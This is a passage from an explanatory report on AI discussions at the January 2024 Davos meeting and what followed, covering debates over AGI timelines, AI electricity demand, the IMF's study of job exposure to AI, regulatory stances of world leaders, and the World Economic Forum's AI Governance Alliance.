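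Ng and Lee were more interested in what engineers could do straight away. Ng said people are also bad at multiplying large numbers in their heads, and that a model did much better with the equivalent of a scratchpad. Lee suggested connecting models to search engines and mathematical software. He accepted this was inelegant, but thought it would hide many of the faults while researchers worked on something better.

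They also differed over whether AGI was the right goal. LeCun wanted to discover the principles of intelligence by building it, as engineers had learned about flight by building aeroplanes. Koller doubted that building aeroplanes had taught people how birds fly. She preferred to use AI for problems people are bad at, such as finding faint patterns in biological data. Ng thought AGI was a fine goal for some researchers, but noted that it is defined by human strengths, which may be a bad fit for what machines do well.

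### Electricity

At a Bloomberg event on 16 January, Altman also said that AI would need far more electricity than people expected, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Altman says at Davos future AI depends on energy breakthrough* (2024). He said there was "no way to get there without a breakthrough", such as nuclear fusion or much cheaper solar power with storage. Reuters noted that he had invested $375 million in the fusion company Helion Energy in 2021.

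Nadella was calmer when Schwab asked him about the same problem that day. He said computing used 2% to 3% of the world's power, and considered what would happen if that doubled. He argued that the cost of running AI was falling fast, that Microsoft's purchases were encouraging new wind, solar and nuclear projects, and that AI could speed up energy research. He cited a battery material, found with Microsoft's AI, that needs 70% less lithium. Falling costs may not reduce total power use, however, because people use more of something when it gets cheaper. Three months later an executive at the chip designer Arm suggested that AI could use a quarter of all American electricity by 2030, Fortune (2024) reported.

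### How far off human-level AI was

At the Bloomberg event, Altman said AGI could arrive in the "reasonably close-ish future" but would change the world and people's jobs "much less than we all think", according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Washington. At an Economist event with Nadella, he predicted that people would "freak out for two weeks" and then carry on as before, VentureBeat reported. He expected AGI to come gradually, with a much better model each year. People had reacted to GPT-4 in a similar way, he said in GZERO Media's *Different views*, panicking briefly and then complaining that it was slow.

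Altman sounded more worried on the Thursday panel, where he said that every step towards very powerful AI added "10 crazy points" to everybody's character. Both remarks could be right, since the people building AI may feel enormous pressure while most offices change slowly. But life could go on as before largely because GPT-4 could not do most people's jobs, so the reaction to GPT-4 is weak evidence of how people would react to AGI.

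Gomez also expected AGI "quite soon", if the term meant being better than humans at nearly everything, but thought companies might need decades to adopt it fully. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer of Google DeepMind, said that "no one knows" when AGI will arrive and that her colleagues disagreed about the timing. She thought it more useful to ask what it might look like and how to handle it responsibly. LeCun said an assistant with human-level intelligence was "not for tomorrow" and that the necessary breakthroughs could take one year or ten.

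Suleyman suggested a test whose result outsiders could check. An AI would have to invent a product, get it manufactured, market it and sell it at a profit. He said on the Thursday that AI would be able to do this within five years (Business Insider, 2024).

Since then, AI has advanced fastest at tasks done on a computer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025, and that the figure was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In Davos, Ng had described AI agents that would work on their own for half an hour, but said they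 did not fully work yet.

LeCun's claim that language models were saturating has therefore held up poorly, at least for software. Ng and Lee were right that tools and engineering could improve the models a great deal. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so they provide much less evidence about LeCun's other claim, that such models do not understand the physical world. LeCun still held his view in January 2026, when he and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said in Davos that language models were not a path to human-level intelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis called the systems of that time "nowhere near" AGI.

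By October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). In November his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, and provisionally at 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Both forecasts come from people building the technology and may be wrong. Altman's "close-ish" is vague enough to fit both of them, as well as a date ten years later. Suleyman's five years end in January 2029.

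## What governments and international bodies said about jobs, inequality and rules

Company leaders in Davos disagreed about when AI would match human abilities, but officials had more immediate concerns, starting with jobs. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and monitors the world economy, had just published *Gen-AI*, a study of AI and work. In it, Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) estimated that almost 40% of workers worldwide had occupations "exposed" to AI, rising to about 60% in advanced economies. These figures are not a forecast of job losses.

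### What the IMF measured

The researchers defined exposure as the overlap between what AI can do and the abilities an occupation requires. They combined it with a measure of complementarity, which is how likely AI is to help the worker instead of taking over. Complementarity depends on the training an occupation needs and on its social, ethical and physical setting.

Judges and office clerks both work with text, so both are highly exposed to AI. AI could replace clerks, but it would probably make judges more productive, because people are unlikely to let a machine hand down verdicts unsupervised. Surgeons and lawyers are like judges in this respect, and telemarketers are like clerks. Dishwashers have little exposure to AI.

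| Share of employment | Exposed, AI more likely to help | Exposed, AI more likely to replace | All exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| Emerging economies | 16% | 24% | 40% |
| Low-income countries | 8% | 18% | 26% |

Gita Gopinath, then the IMF's second-in-command, summarised the study at a session on banking. She said about half of the exposed 40% would become more productive and the other half would "have a hard time", perhaps with lower wages or lost jobs, according to Whiting (2024), in *From Sam Altman to António Guterres*. Her summary slightly understated the risk. In the study, "about half" describes only advanced economies, where slightly more than half of exposed jobs are at greater risk. That share is 60% in emerging economies and almost 70% in low-income countries, so the worldwide share must also be more than half.

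The 40% is also relative. The researchers counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored above the median, so the figure is the share of people who work in the more exposed half of occupations. If AI improved equally at every kind of work, the figure would not change.

### From exposure to job losses

Suppose ten clerks answer 200 letters a day, and AI doubles the number each can handle from 20 to 40. If the office still receives 200 letters, it needs only five clerks. If cheaper replies bring in 400 letters, it needs all ten, and at 600 it must hire five more. All ten clerks are exposed to AI in each case, but they all keep their jobs only if demand grows at least as fast as output per worker.

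Hadi Partovi, the head of the education organisation Code.org, said people would lose their jobs mostly to others who knew how to use AI and might be two or three times as productive. But if one person does the work of three, demand must grow for the other two to stay employed, by just as much as if a machine had replaced them.

Gilbert Houngbo, head of the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, thought millions of jobs would disappear and millions would appear, but he did not expect an "employment apocalypse". He called for retraining and lifelong learning. Even if as many jobs appear as disappear, the people who lose jobs may not get the new ones. Cazzaniga and colleagues looked at past job changes in Britain and Brazil. Among graduates who left occupations that AI might now take over, more than a third moved to occupations where it would probably help. Workers without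 degrees were less likely to make that move.

The study gives other reasons to expect more inequality. The jobs at risk are spread fairly evenly across income levels, but those that AI would improve are concentrated among high earners, and shareholders in AI companies would also gain. Most incomes could still rise if productivity grew enough. The World Economic Forum's *Unlocking Value from Generative AI* (2024) drew attention to clerical work, which women have traditionally done. If such jobs disappear in developing countries, women there could lose one of their main routes into paid employment.

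IT-Online (2024) reported that Christy Hoffman, head of UNI Global Union, a federation of service workers' unions, wanted workers to have a say in the risks and deployment of AI through collective bargaining. In the office with 200 letters, a union could negotiate shorter hours for all ten clerks or retraining for five of them, which would help them more than general advice to learn new skills.

### Young workers in 2026

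By late 2026, evidence was mixed on whether AI was reducing young people's employment. The Stanford study *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that there was no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

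These findings are compatible if some employers are recruiting fewer beginners and keeping the staff they have. But youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must explain at least part of the decline there.

In 2024, Cazzaniga and colleagues thought younger workers might adapt more easily and older ones might struggle. That may still be true of people with jobs. The researchers also cited evidence that earlier automation in the United States had hurt job seekers more than people already in work. That evidence is closer to the Stanford and French results. If AI follows that pattern, unions will find it harder to help job seekers, because they bargain mainly for existing staff.

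### How strictly to control AI

On 17 January, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned that runaway climate change and the runaway development of AI "without guard rails" both posed "serious, even existential threats", according to the United Nations' *At Davos Forum, Secretary-General Warns of Global Norms Collapsing*. He did not explain how AI might threaten human existence. He said that each new version of generative AI made serious unintended consequences more likely, that the technology would probably worsen inequality, and that some powerful companies were chasing profits with "a clear disregard for human rights".

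Guterres wanted governments to work urgently with technology companies on frameworks for managing risk, and to monitor any harm. He also called for a systematic effort to give developing countries access to AI, with the UN as the main convener. Although he had just criticised the industry, he sought its help because it had most of the expertise. Companies can tell a government how a system fails, but they are poorly placed to decide how much risk the public should accept, since other people bear much of it.

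Li Qiang, China's premier, called AI a "double-edged sword" that could advance civilisation but also endanger security and ethics. He told Schwab that AI should be people-centred and benefit everyone, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024). In his speech he had also asked countries to remove barriers to the movement of technology. He did not name the United States, which had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022.

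Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, described herself as a "tech optimist". She wanted European businesses to adopt AI faster and Europe to set an example of responsible use. She said that the global race had already begun and that "first movers will be rewarded". The EU was then completing its AI Act, so she was promoting both adoption and binding rules.

Jeremy Hunt, Britain's finance minister, wanted "light touch" regulation. He accepted the need for some guard rails and said the West should talk to China to prevent an arms race, according to *Governments need ‘light touch’ regulation on AI, cautions Jeremy Hunt* (Saker-Clark, 2024). City AM's *AI could help us with vaccines and tax cuts* reported that he hoped AI would make public services productive enough to allow lower taxes, and would cut the wait for a vaccine in the next pandemic from a year to a month.

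The Covid-19 vaccine is a poor argument for light rules on AI. Scientists designed the first successful vaccines very quickly, and testing and production took most of that year. Testing also slows drug development. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a possible treatment for lung scarring in under 18 months, according to the World Economic Forum. The drug was in the second of the usual three stages of human trials in January 2024, and the company did not treat the first patient in the third stage until September 2026, according to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (2026). Light regulation of AI would do little to shorten those trials.

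Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called for a global approach to regulation, Markovitz reported. He told AFP that he had arrived in Davos optimistic about countries working together on AI and that "nothing has changed", according to Mizzima (2024). Microsoft sells in most of the world, so it has an interest in following one set of rules.

### Where the positions conflict

All five wanted AI to do good and favoured some form of cooperation, but they also had disagreements. Hunt said people still did not fully understand AI's potential, and concluded that governments should hold back. Guterres saw a similar uncertainty, the danger of unintended consequences, as a reason to act urgently. Hunt's approach, like Altman's iterative deployment, works best where people can correct a mistake later, as with a chatbot that gives bad tax advice.

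Smith's global approach leaves open whose rules everyone would adopt. Hunt and von der Leyen could both support global rules while each expecting them to resemble their own. The World Economic Forum's *Generative AI Governance* (2024) compared several models. The EU was sorting AI systems by the harm they could cause, while China had issued detailed requirements for generative AI. Canada had a voluntary code of principles that companies could interpret for themselves, and Japan's guidelines focused on results without prescribing how to achieve them. A company could follow the Canadian code and still break Chinese law.

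If AI is a race that rewards the first countries to adopt it, as von der Leyen suggested, each country has a reason to keep its rules lighter than its neighbours'. Li's request for open technology also conflicts with Hunt's wish to keep AI from "rogue actors", because the same chips and software can serve a hospital or an army. Governments would have to agree on which buyers to trust, and they had not done so.

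### The Forum's alliance and its papers

The Forum's main answer was the AI Governance Alliance, which Brende had recommended before the meeting. It had more than 250 members from over 200 organisations, according to the Forum's *AI Governance Alliance Briefing Paper Series* (2024). Eleven of the 17 people on its steering committee came from companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others were three academics and ministers from Rwanda, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The committee had no trade unionist or civil liberties campaigner, although the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Center for AI Safety, a research group, contributed to the paper on governance.

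The Alliance published three papers on 18 January, working with IBM Consulting and Accenture, which both advise companies on using AI. The World Economic Forum's *Presidio AI Framework* (2024) mainly recommends adding safeguards as early as possible. If a developer removes a dangerous ability before releasing a model, the many companies that may build on it don't each have to block that ability themselves. The Forum divides responsibility among those who create a model, those who adapt it, those who use it directly and those who use an application built on it.

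It also recommended that developers attack their own models to find weaknesses, document how they made them, restrict harmful uses and consider hidden marks that identify AI-generated content. It acknowledged that these measures have limits. For example, testers may miss unknown dangers before a mass release, and people can remove the marks. The advice is specific and useful, but voluntary.

In *Unlocking Value from Generative AI*, the Forum advised organisations that want to adopt the technology to judge each possible use by its effect on the business, its cost, and whether they have the data, staff and oversight to manage it. They should then share responsibility for the results, explain their plans openly and retrain staff, though none of this advice rules out dismissing clerks.

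In *Generative AI Governance*, the Forum asked governments to make their rules and technical standards compatible, so that companies would not face a different system in every country. It favoured flexible methods such as "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test AI under supervision. It also wanted developing countries to help write the rules, noting that 114 of 193 countries had no national AI strategy. The Forum set out arguments on both sides but did not choose between giving priority to existential risks or present harms, or decide whether powerful models should be open. That is understandable, as its members disagreed, but those were two of the hardest decisions governments faced.

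### Access and affordability

Along with the papers, the World Economic Forum (2024) announced a plan to widen access to AI. It called for better data in more countries, more access to computing power, models adapted to local needs, education, and local expertise. A model trained mainly on English text may be little help to a farmer who speaks Kinyarwanda, and adapting it takes local data and computing power. The announcement included no budget, target or deadline.

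Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister and a member of the steering committee, saw AI as more of an opportunity than a threat for developing countries. She argued that Africa could adopt new technology easily because it had a young population and few old systems to replace. But if people could not afford AI, she said, it would widen the digital divide. She was concerned about device prices, digital skills and computing power. According to Digital Watch's *Press Conference* (2024), an AI-generated summary of the launch, she said only 10% of countries owned all the computing capacity, presumably the kind needed to develop AI.

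Her point about devices exposes a gap in the Forum's plan. Cheaper computing power helps a university or a start-up in Kigali, but it does nothing directly for someone without a smartphone. According to Digital Watch, 2.6 billion people still had no internet connection. Diplo thought developing countries would get more from investing in education and public digital systems than from focusing on AI alone.

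Others in Davos made more concrete offers. Omar Al Olama, the Emirati minister for AI, pointed to Falcon, a language model his country had released for others to use. Switzerland launched an international network to develop and test AI for humanitarian work and the UN's development goals. Both could save poorer countries the cost of building a model from scratch, though those countries would still need computers to run one.

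### "Clichés" and the case for meeting

Diplo's Digital Watch concluded that the week's discussions of governance were "predictably filled with clichés", such as the need for global regulation and for a balance between rules and innovation. It wanted concrete suggestions, and someone to ask why societies had been so unprepared for AI. The Stack, a technology news site, also found "little how-to" in the calls for guard rails.

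This is fair to most of the speeches, but less so to the *Presidio AI Framework*, which has plenty of practical advice for developers. The vague part was enforcement. Diplo also thought that differences between national rules could be useful, because countries could see which worked best. That runs against the Forum's push for compatibility. The argument is good where a bad rule affects only one country, but weaker for dangers that cross borders, such as AI-assisted hacking.

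In *At Davos, leaders talked big on rebuilding trust*, Associated Press reporters Kinnard and Keaten (2024) found trust "clearly in short supply" and doubted that the meeting had done much to restore it. Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, told them that participants had a "weird commitment" to optimism, which she thought served to protect their privileges. Rich Lesser, the chairman of Boston Consulting Group, said no single meeting could rebuild trust, but thousands of conversations could be a starting point.

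The Forum defended itself in a similar way. Brende called the meeting "a vital platform for inclusive dialogue", and the Forum wrote in *Generative AI Governance* that its role was to "convene diverse voices from around the world" and urge them to act. This is a reasonable answer to people who expected the Forum to produce rules. But an organisation that brings people together depends heavily on whom it chooses, and companies held most of the seats on the Alliance's steering committee.

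### The Alliance and the meetings since 2024

The Forum has since renamed the group the AI Global Alliance, dropping "governance", and now puts more emphasis on adoption. The alliance has more than 1,200 individual members, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Global Alliance*. It published a guide to regulating generative AI in October 2024 and one on evaluating and governing AI agents in November 2025, along with many reports for industry. The timeline in the World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance* lists only reports and gatherings and gives no figures for the computing power or adapted models that have reached poorer countries.

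At the January 2025 meeting, Diplo found AI governance "in confusion and flux", according to Digital Watch's *World Economic Forum 2025 at Davos* (2025). Speakers had largely turned to business uses and more immediate risks such as job losses and cyberattacks, although the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio still warned about losing control of AI. In January 2026, the month of the next meeting, the Alliance published one report on companies' results with AI and another on how countries could invest to compete in AI.
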